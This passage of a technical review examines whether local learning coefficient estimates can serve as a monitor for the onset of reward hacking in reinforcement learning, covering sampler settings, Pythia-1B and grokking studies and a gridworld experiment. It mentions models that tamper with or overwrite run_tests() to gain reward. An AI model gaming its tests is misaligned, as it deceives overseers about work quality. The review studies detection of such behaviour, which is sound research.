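4. Subtract the checkpoint's loss from the average of the remaining losses, and multiply by nβ.

The pull replaces the sharply bounded neighbourhood in the definition of the LLC. Lau and colleagues show that the sampled average recovers the learning coefficient of the posterior that includes the pull. They only conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that nobody has worked out.

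### What the settings do to a parabola

The loss L = w² has λ = 1/2. Starting from w = 0, the draws follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ + γ), so the estimate is

nβ/(2nβ + γ).

With nβ = 30, a weak pull of γ = 0.01 gives an estimate of 0.50, which is correct, but a pull of γ = 300 gives 0.08. The stronger pull mostly determines how far the draws spread. Their variance would be 1/300 with no loss at all, and the loss only reduces it to 1/360.

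When the pull is strong, the estimate measures curvature instead of λ. For L = cw², the estimate is nβc/(2nβc + γ), which is close to nβc/γ when γ is large. Doubling the curvature then roughly doubles the estimate, although λ is 1/2 for every positive c. If the pull is too weak, the draws can move to another part of the landscape.

λ doesn't depend on nβ or γ, so a natural way to check an estimate is to vary them and look for a plateau, a range of settings over which the estimate stays the same. The table compares the parabola with a four-parameter loss that is much steeper in some parameters than in others, w₁² + 10⁻²w₂² + 10⁻⁴w₃² + 10⁻⁶w₄², both with γ = 1.

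| nβ | Estimate for one parabola (λ = 0.5) | Estimate for four unequal directions (λ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 1.34 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 1.56 |

The estimate for the parabola plateaus almost immediately as nβ increases. The estimate for the other loss doesn't plateau in this range, because each increase in nβ makes the sampler sensitive to shallower directions. None of the values in the last column equals λ, even though the sampling worked correctly.

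Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the parameters don't travel far enough and the estimate comes out low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run blow up. They recommend a check borrowed from a more exact sampler, which computes how likely it would be to accept each step. The average should be between 0.9 and 0.95, and a lower value means the step is too large. (Their guide recommends increasing the step in that case, which appears to be a slip.)

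The run must also be long enough for the draws to spread out. Until they do, the loss climbs from its value at the checkpoint. Including this early stretch, called the burn-in, biases the estimate downwards. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each run in most of their experiments. They warn that even a slow upward slope in the remaining losses can mean a serious underestimate.

### Networks with known answers

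Deep linear networks provide the best test of the estimator because mathematicians have worked out their λ exactly. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, which is equivalent to multiplying it by a single matrix. Many sets of matrices have the same product, so the loss landscape is degenerate. Lau and colleagues found good agreement between estimated and exact values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, they compared each estimate with the lowest λ among all perfect solutions, and the solution they sampled around could have had a higher λ.

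In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) removed this ambiguity by constructing solutions whose own λ they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate solutions a network has, and others were more typical. They compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD adjust each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradient, while SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum. Each sampler ran for 50,000 steps on each of 100 problems.

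The tests at the most degenerate solutions used networks of four sizes, from 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where its average error was close to zero. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from one network to the next. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters but smaller at 100 million. Plain SGLD probably does worse because it uses the same step size for every parameter, and a step small enough for the steepest direction explores the flat ones very slowly.

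Calculating λ for more typical solutions is so laborious that Hitchcock and Hoogland could test only networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. On these networks, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical solutions but too low at the most degenerate ones. Estimates from RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were systematically too high at typical solutions, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain. The two momentum methods did best overall. Nobody knows which sampler would be best at typical solutions in a large network, and a trained model may well be closer to that case.

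Hitchcock and Hoogland still recommend RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. If the step size is too large, its estimates rise far above d/2, the maximum for a model with d parameters, or the run ends in an error. When they estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a small language model, plain SGLD gave inconsistent curves over training, and at too large a step size it could return a plausible but wrong number with no warning. Adam-SGLD also got worse gradually in the linear networks. Easily noticed failures matter because, in the small-network comparison, they chose each sampler's step size by its accuracy, which requires knowing the true LLC.

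Deep linear networks also don't test the estimator on every kind of degeneracy. In these networks, λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. The loss w⁴ has one such direction but a λ of 1/4 rather than 1/2, so the benchmark doesn't include degeneracies like it.

### No guarantee that the sampler converges

The known proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume that the gradient doesn't grow too fast with distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. A single parameter w with loss w⁴ shows the problem. With nβ = 30 and a step size of 0.001, the gradient part of an update is −0.06w³. Beyond |w| ≈ 5.8, this overshoots the minimum and moves the parameter further out than it started, so the next step is larger still. Given unlimited time, the noise would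 carry the parameter that far.

In practice, sampling runs are short and start at a minimum, and in the benchmark they often give good estimates. No theorem explains why, and Hitchcock and Hoogland list this as an open problem. A sampler that works on deep linear networks could therefore fail on a language model without contradicting any known result.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

During training, the loss usually still slopes downwards in some direction, and even a slight slope can dominate the estimate. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates that a loss that is exactly linear with slope s gives an estimate of −(nβ)²s²/γ. With nβ = 30, γ = 1 and s = 0.1, the estimate is −9, while a curved direction contributes at most 0.5. A true LLC is never negative, so a negative estimate shows that the sampler has found lower loss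 than it started with.

The two-behaviour policy from earlier shows what this could mean for reward hacking. It tampers with its tests with probability p, its proxy regret is 2.1(1 − p), and one parameter sets the log-odds of p. With nβ = 30 and γ = 1, a sampler started at p = 0.5 moves towards more tampering, and the estimate is about −28. At p = 0.001, the estimate depends on the length of the run because the regret is almost flat around the checkpoint. A short run gives about −0.05, which looks like the result for an unused parameter. A long enough run crosses the flat stretch and reaches policies that tamper often, and the estimate falls to about −52.

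A long run of this kind might even serve as a warning by finding an exploit that training has not yet reached. But it would be searching for lower regret rather than measuring degeneracy, so it would respond the same way to a better honest solution nearby.

### Noise in the evaluations

Another estimator uses the variance of the loss across draws and doesn't need the checkpoint's loss. When the volume law holds, this variance is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying it by (nβ)² gives λ. For w², the result is again 1/2. But researchers measure each loss on a random batch of data, and the batch noise adds to the variance, whereas it averages out in the usual estimator.

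Cai's correction measures the loss on several independent batches at every sampled setting. Differences between batches at the same setting can only be noise, so the correction subtracts their contribution. Cai tried this on five training runs of small networks that classify handwritten digits. At epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the data), noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Noise can also reverse the apparent direction of a change. Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected measure fell in all five runs, while the corrected one dipped in mid-training and then rose again.

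The correction removes noise in the loss measurements but not errors in where the sampler goes. A slope also raises the variance by exactly as much as it lowers the usual estimate. At a checkpoint that isn't a minimum, the rebound could therefore come from a steeper slope or from a change in degeneracy.

### Pythia-1B: how far is "nearby"?

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to learning coefficient estimates in language models. Ji and colleagues studied how Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket in strings of nested brackets, using all 154 of the model's released checkpoints. They estimated the learning coefficient separately for each of its 144 components (attention heads and the blocks between them). They had already identified 26 components that perform the task,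 by interfering with the model and observing its predictions.

They found that standard SGLD moves each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. This happens because the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak to counter the added noise. With their settings for a single attention head (160 steps with a step size of 0.000025), the noise alone spreads each weight by about 0.06. The pull, with γ = 0.012, would undo only about 0.002% of a displacement over the whole run. In effect, the draws stay near the checkpoint because the run is short.

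When the pull is strong enough to preserve the model's predictions, the loss has almost no influence on the draws, as with the parabola at γ = 300. Ji and colleagues describe this as being left with only the prior. None of their settings keeps the draws close while still letting them respond to the loss.

They therefore drew small random displacements directly and kept only those that left the predictions nearly unchanged. When they moved weights by about 10% of their typical size, all draws qualified in 88.5% of the component-checkpoint pairs in their main panel. At 20%, this fell to 52%. The usual draws move weights by several times their size, far outside the region where predictions stay nearly unchanged.

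Inside it, the loss is almost exactly a parabola in every direction. Its curvature is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to small changes in its parameters. For displacements of 2.5%, the average rise in loss matched the Fisher prediction to within 0.04%. At a high value of nβ, effects other than curvature contributed a median of 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate also had no plateau. In the upper part of the range examined, raising nβ tenfold made the estimate about four times as large because the model, like the second loss in the table above, has directions of every steepness.

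The measurement still has some value. If the loss is a parabola in every direction that matters, λ is half the number of those directions, and curvature is the right thing to measure. But singular learning theory is supposed to improve on curvature by handling directions in which curvature fails, and Ji and colleagues found almost no such directions within the region where the model still behaves like the original Pythia-1B.

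Over training, the standard SGLD estimates correlated with how much faster than a parabola the loss grows (partial rank correlation 0.50) but not with total curvature (−0.07). Ji and colleagues describe this faster growth as a trend shared by the whole model, not a sign of what a component does. But the estimates also tracked the model's learning of the distance to the last unmatched bracket, which none of the local measurements did. The standard estimator may therefore be a useful probe of training without measuring the geometry close to the trained model.

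Changes in a component's total curvature between checkpoints correlated with changes in the damage from removing it, with a median partial correlation of 0.51. But replacing the component's own damage with the median across all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50, so most of the agreement comes from changes in the model as a whole. This is a serious weakness for locating a mechanism. A model-wide signal would still be enough to detect that a model has started to exploit its reward, provided that ordinary learning didn't produce it too.

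These results cover single components of one model on one artificial task, with the model's own predictions as the reference. Estimates for a whole model on its training loss might behave differently. To claim that they do, a study would need to report how far the draws moved and what curvature alone predicts.

### Values, rankings and changes

Estimates of the learning coefficient are least reliable as absolute values. Nobody knows the true λ of a language model, and small changes to the sampling procedure can change the estimate a lot. When Ji and colleagues averaged the loss over only the last 60 draws of each SGLD run instead of the entire run, the estimates were typically 1.9 times as large. In 90.5% of cases, the loss was still rising during those last 60 draws, so a longer run would probably have given an even higher estimate.

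The ranking of estimates is more robust than their values. The same change of method barely changed the order of the 144 components, with a median correlation of 0.994. In deep linear networks, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD ranked solutions correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. Lau and colleagues also compared ResNet18 image classifiers trained with different hyperparameters, using the same sampler settings throughout. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

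Compressibility provides an outside check on how LLC estimates rank solutions. A solution with a low λ needs little precision, so it should still perform well when its weights are stored in fewer bits. Urdshals and colleagues tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2026) on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that LLC estimates correlated closely with how far they could compress the models. This is encouraging, but the two measurements are not fully independent. Both involve small changes to the weights, so curvature alone could explain much of the agreement.

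A stable ranking of components by LLC can still depend on the data. For the final Pythia-1B checkpoint, LLC estimates from a more careful sampler put components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

Changes in the estimated LLC within one run matter most for detecting the onset of exploitation. The network, data and sampler settings stay the same, so any constant error cancels when checkpoints are compared. LLC curves have followed known stages of learning in small transformers, which is good evidence that some changes are real. But the error can vary with degeneracy. Plain SGLD estimates were accurate at typical solutions and too low at very degenerate ones, so they would exaggerate a fall in λ as a model became more degenerate.

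Even the direction of a change in measured curvature can depend on the choice of units. Ji and colleagues measured curvature in units of the weights' final size and in units of their size at each checkpoint. Over training, total curvature for the first attention head in the first layer fell from 0.167 to 0.054 in the first set of units but rose from 0.010 to 0.054 in the second. A smooth change of units leaves the true λ the same but can alter estimates made at a finite distance from the checkpoint.

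Short-term changes are even harder to estimate. Over the whole of training, the SGLD estimates had a correlation of 0.59, after adjusting for time, with how well the distance to the last unmatched bracket could be read from the model. The correlation between their changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.05. Noise probably accounts for part of the drop, since taking differences magnifies it, but an alarm for the onset of exploitation would have to rely on these short-term changes.

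### What reinforcement learning adds

The estimator can be applied to reinforcement learning by replacing loss with regret, as Elliott and colleagues did in their gridworld. The best achievable reward is usually unknown, but it isn't needed, because it cancels when the checkpoint's regret is subtracted from the average regret. The standard choice of β is less helpful here because it assumes a loss made of log-probabilities. Regret scales with the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying nβ by ten.

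If researchers estimate the LLC from each checkpoint's own attempts without reweighting them, the estimate can change only because the policy produces different attempts. They can avoid this by using a fixed set of tasks and generating new attempts for every sampled setting of the parameters, or by reusing old attempts with importance weights.

Importance weights quickly become less reliable as answers get longer. Suppose a small displacement changes the probability of each symbol by about 10%, up or down at random, and an answer has 500 symbols. The logarithm of the importance weight then has a variance of 5, so 10,000 old attempts provide about as much information as 67 new ones. The large displacements that Ji and colleagues observed would make the weights useless.

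Sparse rewards can make the estimate misleading. If a model fails every sampled attempt, and small changes to its parameters don't help, the measured regret is flat in every direction. The estimate is then close to zero, which can be mistaken for a sign of a very simple solution even though the model hasn't found one. The estimate also misses a rare exploit if none of the sampled attempts contains it.

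New attempts avoid the problem with importance weights, but many are needed. Under the reward rule of Deng and colleagues, if half of the attempts earn 3.5 points and the rest earn 0.5, the rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose the sampler's displacements raise the regret by 0.1 on average. Measuring that rise with a standard error of 10% takes 22,500 attempts, about the number used in 88 training steps. Reducing the error to 1% takes 2.25 million, more than the number used in 45 of their average training runs with the larger model. These figures are for measuring the average at one checkpoint and exclude the attempts that SGLD needs to compute its gradients.

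## Do learning stages in neural networks show up in the learning coefficient?

In small networks trained on fixed examples, the estimated LLC rises or falls during most of the learning stages that researchers have examined. However, it barely changes during some stages, and some of its changes don't match any known change in behaviour. Much of the case for using the LLC to detect reward hacking rests on these supervised experiments, so it matters how well the LLC's changes match the learning stages and how researchers found the match.

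### Loss falls while complexity rises

Chen and colleagues published early evidence in 2023 from the toy network that represents six inputs as arrows in a plane. During training, each sudden drop in the loss came with a jump in the estimated LLC as the arrangement of the arrows changed. Chen and colleagues call the loss and LLC curves "opposing staircases".

They offered the staircases as support for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that if training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also moves between those two solutions at some sample size. The switch from pentagon to hexagon occurred in the posterior but never in their training runs. This doesn't count against the hypothesis, which doesn't require every transition in the posterior to occur in training.

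The staircases are consistent with the hypothesis but hardly test it. If solution B has a lower loss and a higher LLC than solution A, the two main terms of the free energy formula guarantee that B overtakes A at some sample size, so any such change fits the hypothesis, whatever caused it. Theories that don't involve a posterior also predict staircases. In deep linear networks, for example, gradient descent passes close to one saddle point after another, and the solution becomes more complex each time.

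The exact values for the toy network show that the hypothesis has to be read loosely. One variant of the pentagon outputs a constant 1/12 in place of the ignored sixth input. It has a loss of 0.062 and an LLC of 8.5, while the plain pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. If we compare only these two and ignore the smaller terms, the variant has more posterior weight than the pentagon above about 1,590 examples. But the hexagon has the same LLC as the variant and a loss of only 0.048, so it has more weight than the variant at every sample size, and the variant never holds most of the posterior. A training run that moved from the pentagon to the variant would therefore have a Bayesian antecedent only if we left the hexagon out of the comparison.

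A move from the variant to the hexagon would cut the loss by more than a fifth but leave the LLC unchanged, so even a perfect LLC estimator would not detect it.

### Cutting a training run at its plateaus

Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide training into stages before they knew what the stages contained. They trained two transformers. One was a language model made of two attention layers, with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and had to infer a new linear rule from a few examples each time. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and used its plateaus, where the slope is close to zero, as the boundaries between stages. This gave five stages for each network.

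They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each stage. The table lists what they found in the first four.

| Network and stage | Training steps | Estimated LLC | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 0–900 | Rises | Learns which token (word or word fragment) tends to follow which |
| Language 2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Learns common longer sequences and starts to use token positions |
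| Language 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Some attention heads start to focus on the previous token |
| Language 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Other heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and use what followed it |
| Regression 1 | 0–1,000 | Rises | Predicts about zero, the best guess that ignores the examples |
| Regression 2 | 1,000–40,000 | Rises | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
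| Regression 3 | 40,000–126,000 | Falls | Gets worse on unusually large inputs, as many weights in the final layers shrink to zero |
| Regression 4 | 126,000–320,000 | Falls | The same decline continues, and the shrinking spreads to earlier layers |

Some of these matches are quite precise. The language model's predictions are closest to two-token statistics near the boundary between its first two stages. Its ability to use earlier text improves sharply in the fourth stage, when induction heads appear. These heads look up earlier occurrences of the current token, and they depend on the previous-token heads.

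Other stages correspond less closely to distinct changes in the network. The language model builds two halves of one mechanism in its third and fourth stages, and the previous-token heads keep strengthening through both. The heads had already begun to connect during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. In the regression network, much the same process occurs in the third and fourth stages. So the evidence that something happened within each stage is stronger than the evidence that the stage boundaries are in the right places.

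Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage of either network. In the regression network, that stage takes up more than a third of training. They may have lacked the right measure, but if nothing changed, an alarm based on LLC plateaus would have been false.

They also started from stages identified from the LLC and then looked for changes to go with them, which favours finding matches. Many quantities change during training, so almost any division into stages would match a few. A stricter test would be to choose the measures of behaviour and structure first, date the changes from those alone, and check whether LLC boundaries fall closer to these dates than random boundaries do.

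The boundaries also depend on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for calling a slope zero. These choices matter little where the LLC turns from rising to falling, because the slope has to cross zero there, but they matter more for a pause within a rise or a fall, as between the first two stages of each network and between the third and fourth stages of the regression network. Hoogland and colleagues also measured the slope against the logarithm of training time. On that scale, the same change per step gives a slope 100 times as steep at step 100,000 as at step 1,000, so a late pause has to be much flatter to fall within the tolerance.

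The stages replicated well. Hoogland and colleagues trained each network with five random seeds, and the first four language stages and all five regression stages appeared in every run. The last language stage split in two in three of the five runs, but estimates late in training were too noisy for them to interpret the split. The overall shape of the curves is therefore a feature of these training set-ups rather than of a single run.

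### Could curvature have shown the same stages?

Hoogland and colleagues also tracked the Hessian's trace (the total curvature) and largest eigenvalues (the steepest curvatures) in the regression network. These showed only one of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000, curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000, curvature rose while the LLC was falling. The researchers conclude that the LLC captures degeneracy that Hessian measures do not detect.

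The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the LLC estimate and the trace can diverge even when the loss is exactly quadratic. By the parabola formula given earlier, a direction with curvature h adds h to the trace but only

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the LLC estimate, which never exceeds one half. Take nβ = 30 and γ = 1, and suppose a network has four directions with curvatures 100, 1, 1 and 1. Its trace is 103 and its LLC estimate is 1.95. If the curvatures change to 200, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the trace almost doubles to 200 while the estimate falls to 0.85. The trace mostly reflects the steepest direction, whereas the estimate roughly counts the directions that are steep enough to matter.

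Showing that the LLC estimate contains more than curvature would require comparing it with the sum of this formula over all directions. Ji and colleagues made a similar comparison in Pythia-1B and found almost nothing beyond curvature close to the model. Still, a count of the steep directions may be a better signal of a change in training than their total curvature, whatever the theory behind it.

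### When a general solution gives way to a specialised one

The experiments of Carroll and colleagues are the closest supervised parallel to the switch to an exploit. Their networks first approach a general method for inferring linear rules, then shift to memorising the rules in the training set. The training loss corresponds to the proxy, and the loss on sequences from new rules corresponds to the true objective. With 16 to 128 rules in the training set, both losses fall at first, but then the loss on new rules starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. The step at which the loss on new rules is lowest clearly dates the switch.

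The parallel is imperfect because every training sequence pushes the network somewhat towards memorising that sequence's rule, whereas training can reinforce an exploit, such as a permissive run_tests(), only after the model happens to find it.

Carroll and colleagues explain the switch by the trade-off in the free energy formula, since the general method is simpler and memorising is more accurate. With more rules, the memorising solution should become more complex and its advantage in loss should shrink, both of which should delay the switch. The switch did come later with each increase in the number of rules, across all seven values from 16 to 128. It came at step 2,570 with 16 rules, 3,180 with 32, 9,200 with 64 and 14,700 with 128.

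This order has a simpler explanation. With eight times as many rules, each rule appears an eighth as often, so a network would need about eight times as many steps to see each rule the same number of times. The switch came after 5.7 times as many steps. The learning rate also rose steadily over the first 50,000 steps, so later steps changed the network more than earlier ones. The delay fits the free energy account, but it would probably have appeared even if that account were wrong.

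The complexity part of the explanation relies on LLC estimates from fully trained networks. The estimate for the general method comes from a separate network trained on a new rule every time, not from the memorising networks before they switched. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of rules, as expected, but to the researchers' surprise it levelled off above 32 rules. If those estimates are right, growing complexity can't explain why the switch came more than four times later with 128 rules than with 32. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have only partly memorised the larger sets.

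Their LLC curves during training are more informative for detection. In some of the networks with fewer rules, the LLC spiked around the switch, as the theory predicts for a move to a more complex solution. In those with more rules, the spike was weaker or absent, although their LLC stayed somewhat above that of the network that always saw new rules. In these cases, the switch came close to or during a fall in the LLC that affected all the networks and may come from the same shrinking of weights that Hoogland and colleagues observed. Carroll and colleagues suspect that this fall hides the effect of the switch.

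The networks certainly changed solution, but the LLC estimate showed the change clearly in only some of them, even though the researchers knew when it happened and the theory predicted its direction. This is a concern for anyone hoping to detect reward hacking with the LLC. A language model that starts to hack is usually learning other things at the same time, which could hide the change in the same way.

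### Grokking and a falling LLC

In grokking, a network's performance on unseen data suddenly improves. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. The networks fitted the 40% of possible pairs they were trained on almost at once, but did well on the rest only much later. The estimated LLC climbed to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the unseen pairs rose. The published curves average 100 runs with different seeds.

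Cullen and colleagues computed the LLC from the training pairs alone, so the estimate tracked a change that did not appear in training accuracy. A monitor for reward hacking would have to do the same when the proxy reward looks normal. But the trace of the Hessian rose and fell with the LLC until grokking was over, so curvature would have tracked the change just as well. After grokking, the LLC fell further while the trace began to rise. The four-direction example shows that even this divergence can happen on a quadratic landscape.

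Both measures peaked before accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped. In a live run, nobody could identify the peak until the curve had fallen some way from it, so any warning would come later than the peak itself. The results are also averaged over 100 runs, so they don't show whether the peak is clear in a single run.

Grokking does not fit the simple form of the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. The memorising and generalising solutions both have near-zero training loss, so if the generalising one has the lower LLC, the posterior should favour it throughout. Cullen and colleagues therefore use the theory to identify which solution is preferred, and attribute the delay before generalisation to the training algorithm. On this account, the LLC can change suddenly without a Bayesian phase transition, and the same might happen with a simple exploit.

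The fall in the LLC is well supported by observation, but their own formulas don't predict it. For addition modulo p with K hidden neurons, the formula for a typical generalising solution gives K(3p − 1)/2, while the one for memorising gives at most Kp/2. With p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, these are 80,896 and 27,136, so the generalising solution should have about three times the LLC. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen. A generalising solution would have a much lower LLC if it used only a few of its neurons, but Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of neurons, even though networks of every width learned to generalise.

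### Does free energy set the waiting time?

If free energy governs these changes, it might also determine how long they take. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a rule borrowed from chemistry, in which the logarithm of the waiting time depends linearly on the change in free energy between the network's old and new solutions. Of 500 networks trained on the same addition task, 168 grokked. Among those, the relation had the slope Lakkapragada expected, but the points scattered widely around the line.

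A second test used 60 copies of the kind of toy network that Chen and colleagues studied. This time the slope had the opposite sign, and it changed sign again when Lakkapragada used a simpler method to decide where each transition began and ended. Lakkapragada calls this test inconclusive.

The first result is hard to interpret too. Taken literally, the paper's formula implies a slope of the opposite sign to the one Lakkapragada counts as a success. The analogy to chemical reactions is also a problem, because a reaction's speed depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the energy difference between them. Lakkapragada leaves estimating these barriers to future work. Because the calculation uses the free energy after the transition, even a perfect fit could not have forecast a waiting time.

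Lakkapragada also found departures from theory in much simpler models. In networks that multiply their input by two matrices, the LLC depended on the rank as the theory predicts, but the fitted coefficients were 13% to 14% too small. For polynomials, the estimates fell below the theoretical value of about half the number of coefficients, and they fell further when the inputs came from a narrower range. The estimator probably treats a coefficient that barely affects the loss like one that has no effect. For an input of 0.5, the hundredth power is about 10⁻³⁰, so the coefficient on that term has almost no effect on the loss. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients can produce the same function on a narrow range, but two polynomials that agree on any interval are identical. A change in the inputs can therefore change the estimate even when the solution stays the same.

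### Coincidence, cause and prediction

None of these experiments shows that degeneracy causes a network to change. Hoogland and colleagues leave the search for a causal link to future work, despite the word "drives" in their paper's title. The LLC estimate summarises the landscape around the network's current parameters, so a major reorganisation of the network, whatever its cause, will often change the estimate.

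Research on induction heads offers a model for a causal test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that an induction head could form within a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text in a way they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned to do so sooner. The equivalent for the LLC would be to make one solution more degenerate without changing its loss or behaviour, and see whether the network switches at a different time. Changing the number of rules, as Carroll and colleagues did, also alters the loss and the frequency of each rule.

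An experiment by Wang and colleagues, which the survey also describes, partly answers the objection that researchers only matched LLC curves to events they already knew about. They estimated the LLC separately for each attention head of a two-layer model during training. Heads with similar roles had similar curves, and the curves helped reveal a previously undocumented group of heads that memorise common combinations of tokens. So far, this method has worked only in very small models.

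All this evidence comes from small models. Even the smaller of the two Qwen3 models that learned to overwrite run_tests() is about 200 times the size of the language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained. A larger model may learn many things at once, and because the LLC is a single number, their effects on it could be hard to tell apart. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to stand out in the LLC curve. The training method also differs, and only the gridworld experiment of Elliott and colleagues bears directly on reinforcement learning.

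Nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition in training before it happened. Barez and colleagues call the evidence "largely retrospective", since researchers detect transitions and match them to known events only after training has finished. Chen and colleagues accurately predicted a switch, but in a Bayesian posterior rather than in training. Hoogland and colleagues' method would need changes to detect transitions as they happen, because it smooths the whole LLC curve before looking for plateaus, so later checkpoints affect where it places earlier boundaries.

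A live version would also have to work much faster. The shortest stage that Hoogland and colleagues found lasted 900 steps, whereas the exploit in Prime Intellect's runs rose over about 20 steps. To detect such a fast onset, engineers would need an LLC estimate every few steps, each precise enough to show a change from the previous one.

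## What has been measured in reinforcement learning?

The only direct measurements of the LLC during reinforcement learning come from the gridworld of Elliott and colleagues, in which a simulated mouse learns to find cheese. The experiment is cleaner than the supervised ones because the researchers could calculate regret exactly and dated the mouse's changes of policy from its behaviour alone. But the reward was correct throughout, so there was no flaw for the mouse to exploit.

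### A mouse, a corner and some cheese

The grid has 11 by 11 cells with a wall around it. The mouse moves up, down, left or right, and an episode ends when it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese on the first step earns 1 point, and each further step multiplies the reward by a discount rate γ just below 1. The cheese lies in a random cell in a share α of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest.

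The policy is a convolutional network (a type common in image recognition) with about 200,000 parameters. Elliott and colleagues trained it with plain REINFORCE, which makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The mouse and the cheese can be arranged in 14,520 ways, few enough to calculate a policy's expected reward without sampling.

Most runs at the main settings (α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98) went through three phases. In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese is. In phase 2, it takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and picks up the cheese if it can do so on the way. In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese, which is optimal.

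To identify automatically when each phase occurred, the researchers listed the policy's action probabilities in all 14,520 arrangements and measured their distance from the nearest policy that exactly fits each phase's description. They counted a model as being in a phase when this distance was below 15% of its maximum. Varying the cut-off from 8% to 16% changes the typical time between phases 2 and 3 by at most 25%, but the time between phases 1 and 2 by up to 43%. Above 16%, the method detects phase 2 too early.

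### Regret falls and the LLC rises

At each transition, regret fell quickly and the estimated LLC rose quickly, forming the same "opposing staircases" as in the supervised toy network. The table gives means and standard deviations from the two versions of the paper. The November figures come from 25 runs with different random seeds, and the January figures from 23 runs at slightly different settings (α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975).

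| Phase | LLC, November version | LLC, January version | LLC, January version, corner episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: up or left at random | 29.5 ± 6.4 | 30.9 ± 3.4 | 44.6 ± 5.8 |
| 2: to the corner | 125.5 ± 46.5 | 106.8 ± 16.2 | 102.5 ± 34.1 |
| 3: to the cheese | 328.3 ± 84.7 | 561.5 ± 40.5 | 245.7 ± 149.2 |

The order of the phases is the same in every column, but the values are less stable, as with other LLC estimates. The phase 3 value differs a lot between versions.

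The LLC estimate also fell gradually in the second half of phases 2 and 3, while the policy and the regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues' explanation is that training found simpler ways to represent the same policy. The onset of a simple exploit should also lower the LLC, but a slow fall can occur without any change in behaviour, so it isn't enough by itself to show that an exploit has begun.

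The last column is the most relevant to detection. When the cheese is in the corner, the policies of phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret, so they can't be distinguished by reward. The LLC estimate, calculated from these episodes alone, was still more than twice as high on average in phase 3. A monitor for reward hacking would need to be sensitive to changes like this, which don't show up in the reward. But the estimates vary so much that, if they are normally distributed, a cut-off between the two phases would misclassify about a fifth of them. The November version is more cautious about this result, reporting that the transition is "frequently visible" as a spike or a change of slope, with much more variation within and between runs than in the ordinary estimates.

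### How local were the estimates?

The sampler settings suggest that these numbers measure something broader than the geometry right around each policy. An LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in regret, and Elliott and colleagues set nβ to 1,000. An estimate of 328 therefore means that the sampled policies earned 0.33 less than the checkpoint on average, when even an optimal policy earns less than 1 point per episode. The policies sampled around phase 3 were thus almost as bad, on average, as the preceding phase 2 policy, which has a regret of about 0.37 at these settings because it reaches randomly placed cheese in only 29% of episodes.

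The true LLC is defined in the limit as the allowed rise in regret shrinks to zero, so an estimate based on rises this large may be quite different. The estimate is perhaps better read as a measure of how much a policy's performance drops when its parameters are disturbed. The pull towards the checkpoint limits the spread of each weight to about 0.07, roughly 40% of a typical weight in this network. This is still a substantial disturbance, though much smaller than in the standard estimates for Pythia-1B, where Ji and colleagues found that weights moved by several times their typical size.

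Elliott and colleagues checked two simpler explanations. The overall size of the weights rose steadily during training rather than in steps. The LLC estimate is not a linear function of regret, since the averages for the three phases don't lie on a straight line (p = 0.0001 across 23 runs). These checks don't rule out curvature as the explanation.

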